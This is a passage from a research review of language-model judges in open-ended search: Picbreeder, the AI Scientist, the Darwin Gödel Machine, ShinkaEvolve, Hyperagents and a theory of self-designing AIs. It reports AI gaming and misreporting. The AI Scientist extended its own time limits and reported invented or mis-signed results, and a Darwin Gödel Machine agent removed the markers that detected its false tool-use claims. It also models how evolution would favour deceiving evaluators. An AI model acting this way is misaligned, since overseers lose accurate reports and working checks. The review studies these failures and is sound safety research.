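A model that performs better on other tasks won't necessarily make better selections in Picbreeder. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored lower on semantic recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to one form, especially mushrooms. Mixing Gemini models across agents also did worse than using 2.5 Pro for all of them. Two small Qwen models, run locally, produced archives that collapsed completely into noise.

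Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which tended to fill its archives with abstract patterns, also bred a skull. It is cruder than the famous Picbreeder skull, but notable because Woolley and Stanley's automated searches never reached the Picbreeder skull when they targeted it. When Earle and colleagues changed the connection weights in the new skull's network one at a time, the image changed smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull. Similar changes wrecked a skull that other researchers had produced by optimizing a network directly. However, the model-bred network had no single weights that cleanly controlled recognizable features, such as opening the mouth, as the human-bred network does. The comparison is suggestive, but the three skulls looked different to begin with and came from different methods.

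Nearly all of the detailed results come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers tested each remedy separately. Combining a little noise with 100 personalities might work better than either alone. The experiment also put fairly weak pressure on the judge. In Nguyen and colleagues' work, an image replaced its predecessor only if it raised the classifier's confidence, over thousands of generations. In the Picbreeder experiment, no program tried to maximize a rating, and the model's parameters never changed. The unreadable patterns still appeared, so a search that directly rewarded high ratings might well produce more of them.

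No new human raters took part, so the researchers themselves judged the patterns unreadable and the human archive more evocative. They suggest user studies with people as judges. Lehman, Risi and Clune needed only 23 volunteers for their survey of evolved objects. A similar survey could mix unlabeled pictures from both archives and ask what each one shows. If people gave many conflicting answers for the dense patterns, or none, the high semantic coverage would reflect Gemini's captions more than the pictures themselves.

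## Research ideas scored for interest and novelty by language models

In the Picbreeder experiment, Gemini could see the pictures it chose, whereas a model that judges research ideas reads only a description, which it may have written itself. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, built at Sakana AI with university researchers. The system proposes ideas for machine-learning research, tests them and writes papers about them for less than $15 a paper.

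### From idea to archive

People supply a template, which is a small working experiment in code, along with one or two seed ideas. The system then works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the template and the archive of earlier ideas and proposes a new one. It rates its own idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty.
2. The same model checks whether the idea is new. It writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and reads the abstracts of the top ten results. It can search up to ten times before deciding, and its prompt tells it to be "a harsh critic for novelty".
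3. A coding assistant changes the template to implement the idea and runs up to five experiments.
4. The system writes a paper about the results.
5. A reviewer based on GPT-4o scores the paper, and the idea and its review join the archive.

When Lu and colleagues ran this loop, they saved time by having the model propose new ideas without waiting for reviews of earlier papers. Later ideas could therefore build on earlier ones but not on their reviews, and each run stopped after about 50 ideas. The experiments show little about how such an archive would develop over many rounds.

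### Ratings of interest

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They found that the yes-or-no novelty verdict affected what happened to an idea, but that the three ratings apparently did not.

The ratings would not have helped much anyway. In one run that Lu and colleagues published, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each of its first nine ideas 8 or 9 for interestingness and between 7 and 9 for novelty. One idea was to compare standard ways of setting a network's initial weights. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model overrates its ideas.

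Models can do better when they rate work by people. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate how interesting they found 18 problems based on American school mathematics contests. Depending on the model, its average ratings accounted for 48 to 78 percent of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two random groups, one group's ratings accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other's, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did.

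That agreement did not extend to problems that models had written. Three models wrote 90 problems, the researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated a selection without knowing where the problems came from. The highest correlation between any model's ratings and people's was 0.34, or about 11 percent of the variation, and it was not statistically significant. The models that agreed best with people on the contest problems did no better than the others on these.

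The sample was small, but an open-ended search depends on this kind of judgment because its archive fills up with things that models wrote. Gangloff's measurements of agreement used human-written theorems, so they could not have revealed the drop. Nobody had optimized the new problems to please a judge, so the drop may have had nothing to do with Goodhart's law.

Mishra and colleagues also found that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, barely distinguish how interesting a problem is from how difficult it is. The models' difficulty ratings accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with an average of 47 percent for individual people. A search guided by such a model might drift toward problems that are hard but not interesting.

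Most models' ratings also didn't match the spread of human ratings. Combining four models' ratings produced a spread that differed from the human one about as much as the spreads of two random groups of people differed from each other. This gain resembles the one from varied personalities in Picbreeder, although here the variety came from using different models.

### A check that almost everything passed

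The AI Scientist's novelty check passed most ideas. Across three research topics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 146 of 154 ideas, GPT-4o 136, DeepSeek Coder 125 and Llama 3.1 108. Each model checked its own ideas, so a high pass rate could mean better ideas or a more lenient judge. In one run, the check even passed the seed idea, which proposed changing the batch size during training and had a novelty rating of only 4.

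Beel and colleagues tested the system on a topic they knew well, reducing the energy use of recommender systems. GPT-4o proposed ten ideas, and all ten passed the novelty check, as did both seed ideas. The ideas that passed included micro-batching, an established training technique, and e-fold cross-validation, a recent model-testing method that the researchers had supplied themselves. Semantic Scholar had papers on e-fold cross-validation under exactly that name, so the check can miss existing work even when the idea hasn't been reworded. The test covered only one topic, and in earlier trials the system had occasionally rejected an idea.

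### Old ideas in new words

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues published another system for proposing research ideas, along with a large blind study. Experts rated the model's proposals as more novel than those of human researchers.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 documents written by models: 36 new proposals generated with Si's code, four proposals Si had published as examples, and ten papers that Lu and colleagues had showcased. An expert gave a document 5 out of 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if it combined large parts of two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

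The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24 percent. The share is 36 percent if it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. The confirmed cases include three of the ten AI Scientist papers and two of Si's four examples.

The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have inflated their scores. In four cases, the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. The study included no human-written proposals, so it can't show whether people copy less. But the blind raters in Si's study missed at least one of these copies, so a high novelty rating from an expert doesn't establish that an idea is new.

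That copy was a proposal for estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Its central component, a "resonance graph", was the same thing as the original paper's weighted adjacency matrix. A search using the proposal's terms is unlikely to find the original, so the judge probably won't compare the two. The model that writes the proposal therefore also influences which evidence the judge sees.

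Gupta and Pruthi tested how well language models detect copied research proposals. GPT-4o rewrote 480 papers as proposals meant to escape detection. When given the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognized 89 percent of the copies. When they had to find the original through Semantic Scholar, Claude recognized 51 percent and GPT-4o 69 percent. The models were therefore worse at finding the source than at comparing it with the proposal. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals the researchers submitted to it.

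Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work, but this explanation seems unnecessary. Language models readily describe familiar things in new terms, and the check in Si's system discarded only about 1 percent of proposals, so it created little pressure to disguise existing work.

Some systems use a stronger loop that could create that pressure. They reject an idea and ask the model for another until one passes. Suppose the model responds by rewording the same copied idea, and the check has an independent 51 percent chance of catching each version. The chance that at least one of three versions passes is then 1 − 0.51³, or about 87 percent.

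The ideas also repeat one another. Si's system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 remained after it removed near-duplicates. Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 per topic and kept 138. Generating eight times as many candidates thus yielded less than one and a half times as many distinct ideas. Lu and colleagues report very similar ideas across different runs of the AI Scientist and even different models.

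### The same checks with a 2026 model

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven existing novelty checks, including those from two versions of the AI Scientist. The second version, from 2025, asks the model to reflect on an idea's novelty but gives no final verdict, so they added one. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in every check that needed a model.

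The first test measured whether the checks caught copies. Sonnet rewrote recent conference papers as 380 proposals, with disguises ranging from a change of voice to a completely different theoretical starting point. Each check compared a proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original. Liu and colleagues then removed the original and repeated the test. A good check should now accept the proposal, because no paper left in the pool contains its idea.

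The second test used 400 ideas that Sonnet generated from older papers. According to another model, each idea contained at least one contribution that researchers first published after March 2026, so a good check should accept these ideas too.

| Novelty check | Copies rejected, original in pool (of 380) | Copies rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
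| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| Si's system | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The AI Scientist's check, which had passed nearly everything in 2024, now caught every copy but also rejected half of the ideas that researchers later published. The check from Si's system went from discarding 1 percent of proposals to rejecting almost all of them. It rejected nearly as many copies when the original was absent as when it was present, so it was hardly detecting copying.

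The audit used a newer judge and replaced the open literature search with a small pool of closely related papers. Either change could explain the reversal. A check's strictness evidently depends on more than its design, and changing the judge may lead a search to keep quite different ideas.

ClaimNov is Liu and colleagues' own method. It splits a proposal into a few claims and compares each one with similar claims from earlier papers. A model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for complete coverage. With these ratings sorted from highest to lowest as *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and so on, the coverage of a claim is

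(*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

and its novelty is 1 minus the coverage. This average can be too generous. If one paper covers a claim completely and nine others are unrelated to it, the claim still counts as half new. A stronger model therefore makes the final decision after reading the matched claims and their sources.

Judging novelty claim by claim helps because most good research reuses earlier work. Liu and colleagues added one borrowed contribution to each of 100 new ideas, and ClaimNov accepted 91 of them, while the two versions of the AI Scientist's check accepted 18 and 29. When Liu and colleagues changed ClaimNov to reject any proposal with an established central claim, it rejected 57 percent of the ideas that were later published. A search with that rule would lose many ideas that later work could build on.

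CoI-Agent, an earlier system that rejects ideas and asks for new ones, did nearly as well as ClaimNov in the main tests. So a 2026 model can recognize most reworded copies without rejecting much else, at least when the original is among the papers it reads. The audit's pools were too small to test whether the model would find that paper among millions, which was the weak point in Gupta and Pruthi's experiment. The same model wrote the reworded copies and judged them.

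*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a literature search designed to depend less on wording. It breaks a biological hypothesis into parts, such as the treatment and its target, and searches for combinations of their synonyms. It also looks for papers that have a similar meaning but use nonstandard terms. This probably works better in biology, where drugs and genes have known synonyms, than for ideas with newly invented names like "resonance graph".

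Liu and colleagues suggest using a check like ClaimNov as a reward for training models that propose research. The model would then be rewarded for every copy the check missed, and their main tests did not examine a judge whose verdicts were used to train a model.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether ideas that sounded better also led to better research. They took 43 ideas from the earlier blind study, 24 by a model and 19 by experts, and randomly assigned them to researchers within the topics each researcher preferred. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change experimental details but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

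The table compares the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Expert ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| Model ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Model ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

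The model's ideas initially scored higher than the expert ideas on every measure, but their ratings fell significantly more and ended up lower on every measure. The final differences were not significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, so the study shows that the model's ideas lost their early advantage, but not that they were worse.

One possible reason is that Si's system chose its proposals in a tournament that compared them as text, which would favor proposals that read well. The study did not test this explanation. Its ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may do better.

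These results also help defend model judges, because experts overrated the model's ideas. Reviewers misjudged many of the expert ideas too, even though the average ratings for those ideas stayed stable. An idea's ratings before and after it was carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, so reviewers predicted poorly which ideas would succeed. Replacing a model judge with people who read proposals would therefore not reliably check an idea's quality.

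Carrying out an idea is a better test of it, but it is expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, a typical project cost about $2,700 in wages and bonuses, not counting computing and reviews. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists two remedies that their work leaves open: training a model to predict the outcome of an experiment, and using actual outcomes to improve the next ideas. The first would be cheaper, but the predictions would be another proxy. The AI Scientist's archive was supposed to do the second.

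### Experiments the search can edit

The AI Scientist writes and runs its own experiments, which lets it test an idea for a few dollars but also lets it influence the results. Some of its ideas for language modeling scored well because the code leaked information about the text the model was supposed to predict. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. One of its papers reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as an improvement, although lower values were better.

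Beel and colleagues found similar problems. Five of their twelve experiments failed to run, and four of the seven resulting papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. In the test of e-fold cross-validation, the program was supposed to try several values of *e* but always used 2. It also never reran the standard method for comparison, so the new method appeared better.

The automated reviewer is supposed to catch bad papers before later ideas build on them. On 500 conference papers from 2022, it matched the conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers do, with a balanced accuracy of 65 percent compared with their 66. But it accepted 31 percent of the papers the conference had rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17 percent. Beel and colleagues, however, found it too strict. It rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five a conference had accepted.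 It also rejected all seven of the AI Scientist's papers, but missed their most serious errors.

The reviewer sees the paper's text but not the code, so it can't distinguish a real result from an invented one. An experiment works as an outside check, as Lean does in the self-play systems, only if the search cannot edit the code that measures the result.

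## The Darwin Gödel Machine and ShinkaEvolve: programs kept and varied in an archive

The AI Scientist could change the code that measured its results. A search can influence its evidence even more when the candidates are programs that rewrite themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves such programs, in this case coding agents that use a language model to read, write and run code. Jenny Zhang, the first author, also led the work on OMNI.

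The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding benchmarks instead. It starts with one simple agent and repeats five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
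3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and the strongest agents get the longest test.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

The language model inside the agents never changes. The agents improve only the code around it, such as their tools and the order of their steps. For example, the first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but a later one could replace a single passage.

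### How the system picks parents

Let *α* be the share of benchmark tasks an agent solves and *n* the number of its working children. The agent's weight is

*w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + *n*)

and its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the total for the archive. The first factor rises steeply around a score of 50 percent, and the second falls with each child. An agent that solves half of the tasks and has nine children gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One that solves only 20 percent and has no children gets 0.047 × 1, so the two are about equally likely to be picked. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance, which leaves room for stepping stones.

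The second factor, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, counts an agent's children without comparing their code, so it limits how often the system reuses one agent but not how often it reuses similar ones. Suppose the nine children in the example are near-copies that also solve half of the tasks. Each child has a weight of 0.5, so with the parent's 0.05 the family's total is 4.55. A completely different agent with the same score and no children has a weight of 0.5. The family would then supply about nine out of ten parents, just as the flatbreads took over the recipe archive.

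### Results on the benchmarks

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in Python projects. The first agent had solved 20 percent. A second run used Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
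|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change handicapped every later agent. In the full system's SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, so a search that always built on the current best would probably have abandoned that line. The eight-point difference in the table between the full system and such a search is less certain than it looks, because it amounts to only four of the 50 Polyglot tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot did give similar results, averaging 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

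Selection also inflated the Polyglot score. The best agent solved 38 percent of the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many scores favors agents that were lucky on those tasks as well as good ones.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better check by testing each evolved agent on the benchmark that its run had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. These results are evidence of real improvement, which was in doubt because the model that suggested changes could read the private tests of the benchmark used in the run and might have recommended hard-coding the answers.

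Gains did not always carry over to a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 percent of that benchmark's tasks, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point after a switch to either of two Claude models.

### Objective hacking

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to look for agents that did not falsely report using tools. When its prompt grew very long, the language model inside the agents sometimes generated text describing tool use that had not happened. One log contained a report that six software tests had passed, though none had been run. For this goal, the researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks.

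The test relied on markers that the agent's code added to its log whenever the agent used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logs and tried methods such as deleting reports of tool use that never happened. Another agent reached a perfect 2 after two changes to the original code. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so it kept making false claims that the test could no longer detect.

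The paper calls this objective hacking, and it is exploitation in the sense used so far. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They found that agents hacked more often when the code was visible, though they don't say how much more often. Hiding the code presumably makes a flaw harder to find on purpose, but it could not prevent this case, because the evidence came from logs that the agent's own code produced. Ofria's programs in Avida likewise passed his test without access to its code.

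The report doesn't establish that the model meant to cheat. The change replaced the markers with a tidier record format, so it could have been an ordinary cleanup that happened to break the test. Selection would work the same way whether or not the change was deliberate, and any descendants would inherit the broken test along with the perfect score. A more reliable test would record tool use outside the agent, where its code can't alter the record. The researchers caught the exploit by examining what had changed, which is practical with 150 agents but much less so with a million.

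### ShinkaEvolve's novelty filter

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) evolves programs to solve a fixed numerical problem. One such problem is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve tested only 150 programs before finding a better arrangement than the one from AlphaEvolve, a similar system by Google DeepMind.

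ShinkaEvolve takes its main rule for picking parents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, but uses the archive's median score in place of 50 percent. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it also uses an embedding model to measure how similar each new program's code is to the other programs in the same part of the archive. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a model judge decides whether the new program is meaningfully different. This happens before the program runs, so rejected copies are never tested.

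On the circle problem, Lange and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with no filter, with an embedding filter that rejected every program above the similarity threshold, and with both the filter and the judge. The embedding filter improved results substantially, while the judge added only a marginal gain. This fits OMNI's results on plain repeats, where an embedding judge was also enough. The judge has little opportunity to help here because it is given only programs that are nearly identical to an earlier one.

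The filter addresses the flatbread problem, at least for copies with similar code, but it offers almost no protection against exploits. Suppose the program that checks the circles ignores very small overlaps. A candidate could then get a higher score by making every circle slightly too large. The first program to do this might pass the filter because it differs from everything in the archive. Later programs could use the same trick but place the circles by different methods, so they would pass too. The filter might even reject a fix, because a one-line correction to an exploiting program is a near-copy of it.

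The ablation measured how quickly scores rose, so it can't show whether the filter stops exploits. A faster search could also find them sooner.

ShinkaEvolve also lets the user mark the parts of a program that may change, and it rejects any edit that touches the rest. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only a written instruction protected the logging markers. Putting the logging code in a fixed block would have prevented that edit, though a program can sometimes influence a log without editing the code that writes it.

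Lange and colleagues also tested some winners on data that the search had not used. For programming contests, the system selected programs by their scores on public tests, and the researchers then submitted the best ones to private tests. These programs improved on their strong starting points by about 2.3 percent on average. Private tests can expose a program that fits only the public examples, but not a flaw that both sets of tests share.

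### What Hyperagents leaves fixed

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can rewrite their tools but not the procedure used to suggest improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both agents and can therefore change how it makes later changes. In the experiments, hyperagents added features such as persistent memory and a record of past performance.

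The design is meant to help outside programming. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code, but one that gets better at reviewing papers may not. Hyperagents improved at reviewing papers and at designing rewards for robots, and the gains held on separate test tasks. After the researchers moved the hyperagents from those tasks to grading mathematics, the hyperagents were still good at producing better graders. Nearly all of this benefit came from the transferred meta agent.

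The main experiments still fix how the system picks parents and evaluates agents. *Hyperagents* explains that fixing the rule for picking parents isolates the effect of self-modification, because otherwise nobody could tell which change had produced a gain. Its appendix includes preliminary work on letting the system improve that rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper instead cites a limited computing budget as its reason for fixing the rule, and estimates that evolving it too could take exponentially more computing to reach the same results.

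Neither reason concerns safety, but the fixed rule also protects the experiment. An agent that could edit the rule could give its descendants more turns as parents without solving more tasks. Its success would then depend partly on how well it exploited the copying process, as with the parasites in Tierra. Letting agents edit the evaluation would be worse, because a rising score would no longer show that anything had improved.

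### Scores that go out of date

These archives store each program's score from its first test and use it long afterward. A different team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested what happens when the conditions behind that score change in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*.

Their programs decide whether an AI agent may carry out protected actions. The first version checks permission before every action, which is safe but slow. A language model then edits it repeatedly to make it faster. One natural shortcut is to store the answer and check again only when the user's access token, a digital pass, gets a new version number. Programs with this shortcut passed every test.

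The experimenters then added a rule under which one permission could depend on another. Somebody could now withdraw the underlying permission without changing the token's version number, so a program that relied on the number would keep acting without permission. The slow original remained correct.

The main experiment followed 48 separate histories of edits and used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for picking parents and updating the archive. The experiment introduced the new rule after eight rounds. In some histories the system kept using the old scores, while in matched continuations it retested the archive and updated its scores. The table shows the program selected after 60 edits.

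| Scores used | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

With the old scores, the same 22 unsafe programs stayed in place even when the search continued to 100 edits. Every affected archive already contained a correct program, but the old scores ranked the faster, unsafe program above it. Refreshing the scores led the search to select a correct program before the language model had written any new code.

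By then, the original tests had been updated to cover the new rule. The independent tests combined events in ways the original tests had not, and were withheld from both the editing model and the selection step. They found three unsafe programs that the refreshed scores had missed, so keeping scores current can't make up for gaps in the tests.

All 22 unsafe programs came from histories edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, and none from those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate experiment with the policy engine Casbin, old scores kept unsafe programs in 12 of 24 histories. The problem did appear with Sonnet there, so it isn't specific to one model.

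The shortcut was correct under the old rules, so none of these programs had exploited a flaw in the original test. The score stopped predicting safety when the rules changed. A judgment that a program is interesting can also go out of date, because a program that was novel when it entered the archive may now be one of a hundred like it.

### Editing a program and running it

A system with an archive must choose which program to modify next and which program to run. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* examines these choices separately in another set of 72 histories. When the experimenters retested only the programs chosen for modification, the system still ended up running an unsafe program in 22 histories. When they retested only the programs chosen to run, this happened in no histories according to the original tests and in 2 according to the independent tests. Unsafe programs still served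 as parents in 46 of 432 recorded cases.

An archive can keep a flawed program as a stepping stone without releasing it, so the test for release can be stricter than the test for becoming a parent. This eases the conflict between control and creativity that Ecoffet and colleagues described. The separation works less well in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the parent itself edits the code, so choosing an unsafe parent also means running it, at least inside a sandbox.

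Detecting a failure doesn't end it either. If the current program and both proposed replacements fail the tests, a common rule is to keep the current program. When two language models each tried to repair 42 failed programs, all three programs failed in 6 cases for one model and 8 for the other. In every one of these cases, keeping the current program was unsafe and returning to the original was safe. This fallback works only if the original still passes under the new rules. When the team changed the rules so that every stored program failed, the safe choice was to pause until the model wrote one that passed.

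The search still helped under strict testing. In the study's main comparison, systems that fully tested every program before running it ended with correct programs that cost over 43 percent less to run, excluding the cost of the tests.

### A model of programs that design their successors

The experiments cover at most 150 rounds. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks what such selection would do in the long run. In his model, people don't control which descendants a program designs, but they decide how much computing power those descendants receive. This amount is the program's fitness.

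The possible programs form an infinite tree. Each has one parent, and a design never recurs. If program *m* has fitness *f*ₘ and designs program *n* with probability *Q*ₙₘ, the amount of *n* in the next generation is

*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = *Q*ₙₘ · *f*ₘ · *y*ₘ(*t*)

For example, 100 copies of a program with fitness 2 have 200 descendants. If the program designs one successor three-quarters of the time and another the rest of the time, 150 of those descendants will be the first successor and 50 will be the second.

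In biology, R. A. Fisher proved that average fitness can't fall if there is no mutation. Harris shows that self-designing programs have no such guarantee without further assumptions. For example, if each program designs exactly one successor that is slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero.

Long-run success depends on a quantity he calls the lineage exponent. Let *F*₀ be a program's own fitness, *F*₁ the average fitness of its children, and so on. The exponent is the value that

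(*F*₀ · *F*₁ · … · *F*ₛ₋₁)^(1/*s*)

approaches as the number of generations *s* grows, if it settles down at all. Suppose one program has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while another has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After ten generations, the first has 3 descendants and the second has 2⁹ = 512. This is the stepping-stone argument in mathematical form, because a program's current score can be a poor guide to the value of its line.

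Harris then looks for conditions that make fitness rise. One condition is that every program has at least some fixed probability *η* of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and can only copy itself. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit *f*\*, average fitness converges to *f*\*, and nearly all programs end up with fitness close to *f*\*. The locked copies of the fittest programs multiply at a constant rate, and everything else grows more slowly.

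The same condition that ensures high fitness also works against open-ended search. Harris proves that, under this condition, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. New designs may continue to appear, but their share shrinks toward zero.

### When a flaw raises fitness

High fitness is useful only if it correlates with what people want. Let *μ*(*f*) be the average usefulness of programs with fitness *f*. If *μ* is continuous and the conditions above hold, Harris proves that expected usefulness converges to *μ*(*f*\*). But *μ*(*f*\*) need not be high. If usefulness peaks at a moderate fitness and then falls, as in the later stages of Goodhart's law, the population will settle beyond the peak. The result also assumes that no program can do unlimited harm, since even a tiny share of catastrophic programs could outweigh the rest.

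Harris applies this to deception. He divides fitness into a part *f*_C from real capability and a part *f*_D from deceiving the people who evaluate the programs:

*f* = *f*_C + *f*_D

He assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so a program can combine any level of one with any level of the other. Average fitness can then reach its maximum only if the contributions from both do. Even if capability can contribute up to 99 points and deception only 1, the population still ends up with the maximum of both. Reducing what deception adds to fitness may slow its spread, but it doesn't change the outcome as long as deception adds something.

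The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because if each point gained by deception lowered capability by two points, the fittest programs would not deceive at all. Evaluators could try to create such a tradeoff, for example by heavily penalizing the false claims they detect, but selection would then also favor programs that are harder to catch.

Among other simplifications, programs in the model don't communicate, react to people or combine their code, although ShinkaEvolve sometimes combines code from different programs. The theorems describe a limit and give no estimate of how many generations it takes to reach it, so they are of little use for predicting a run of 80 rounds.

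Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the selection pressure for deceiving human evaluators. He acknowledges that this would not end reward hacking. His proof doesn't rely on anything specific to deception, so *f*_D could also stand for points gained from a bug in an automatic test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's test for false claims was automatic, and the agent with the perfect score had disabled it.
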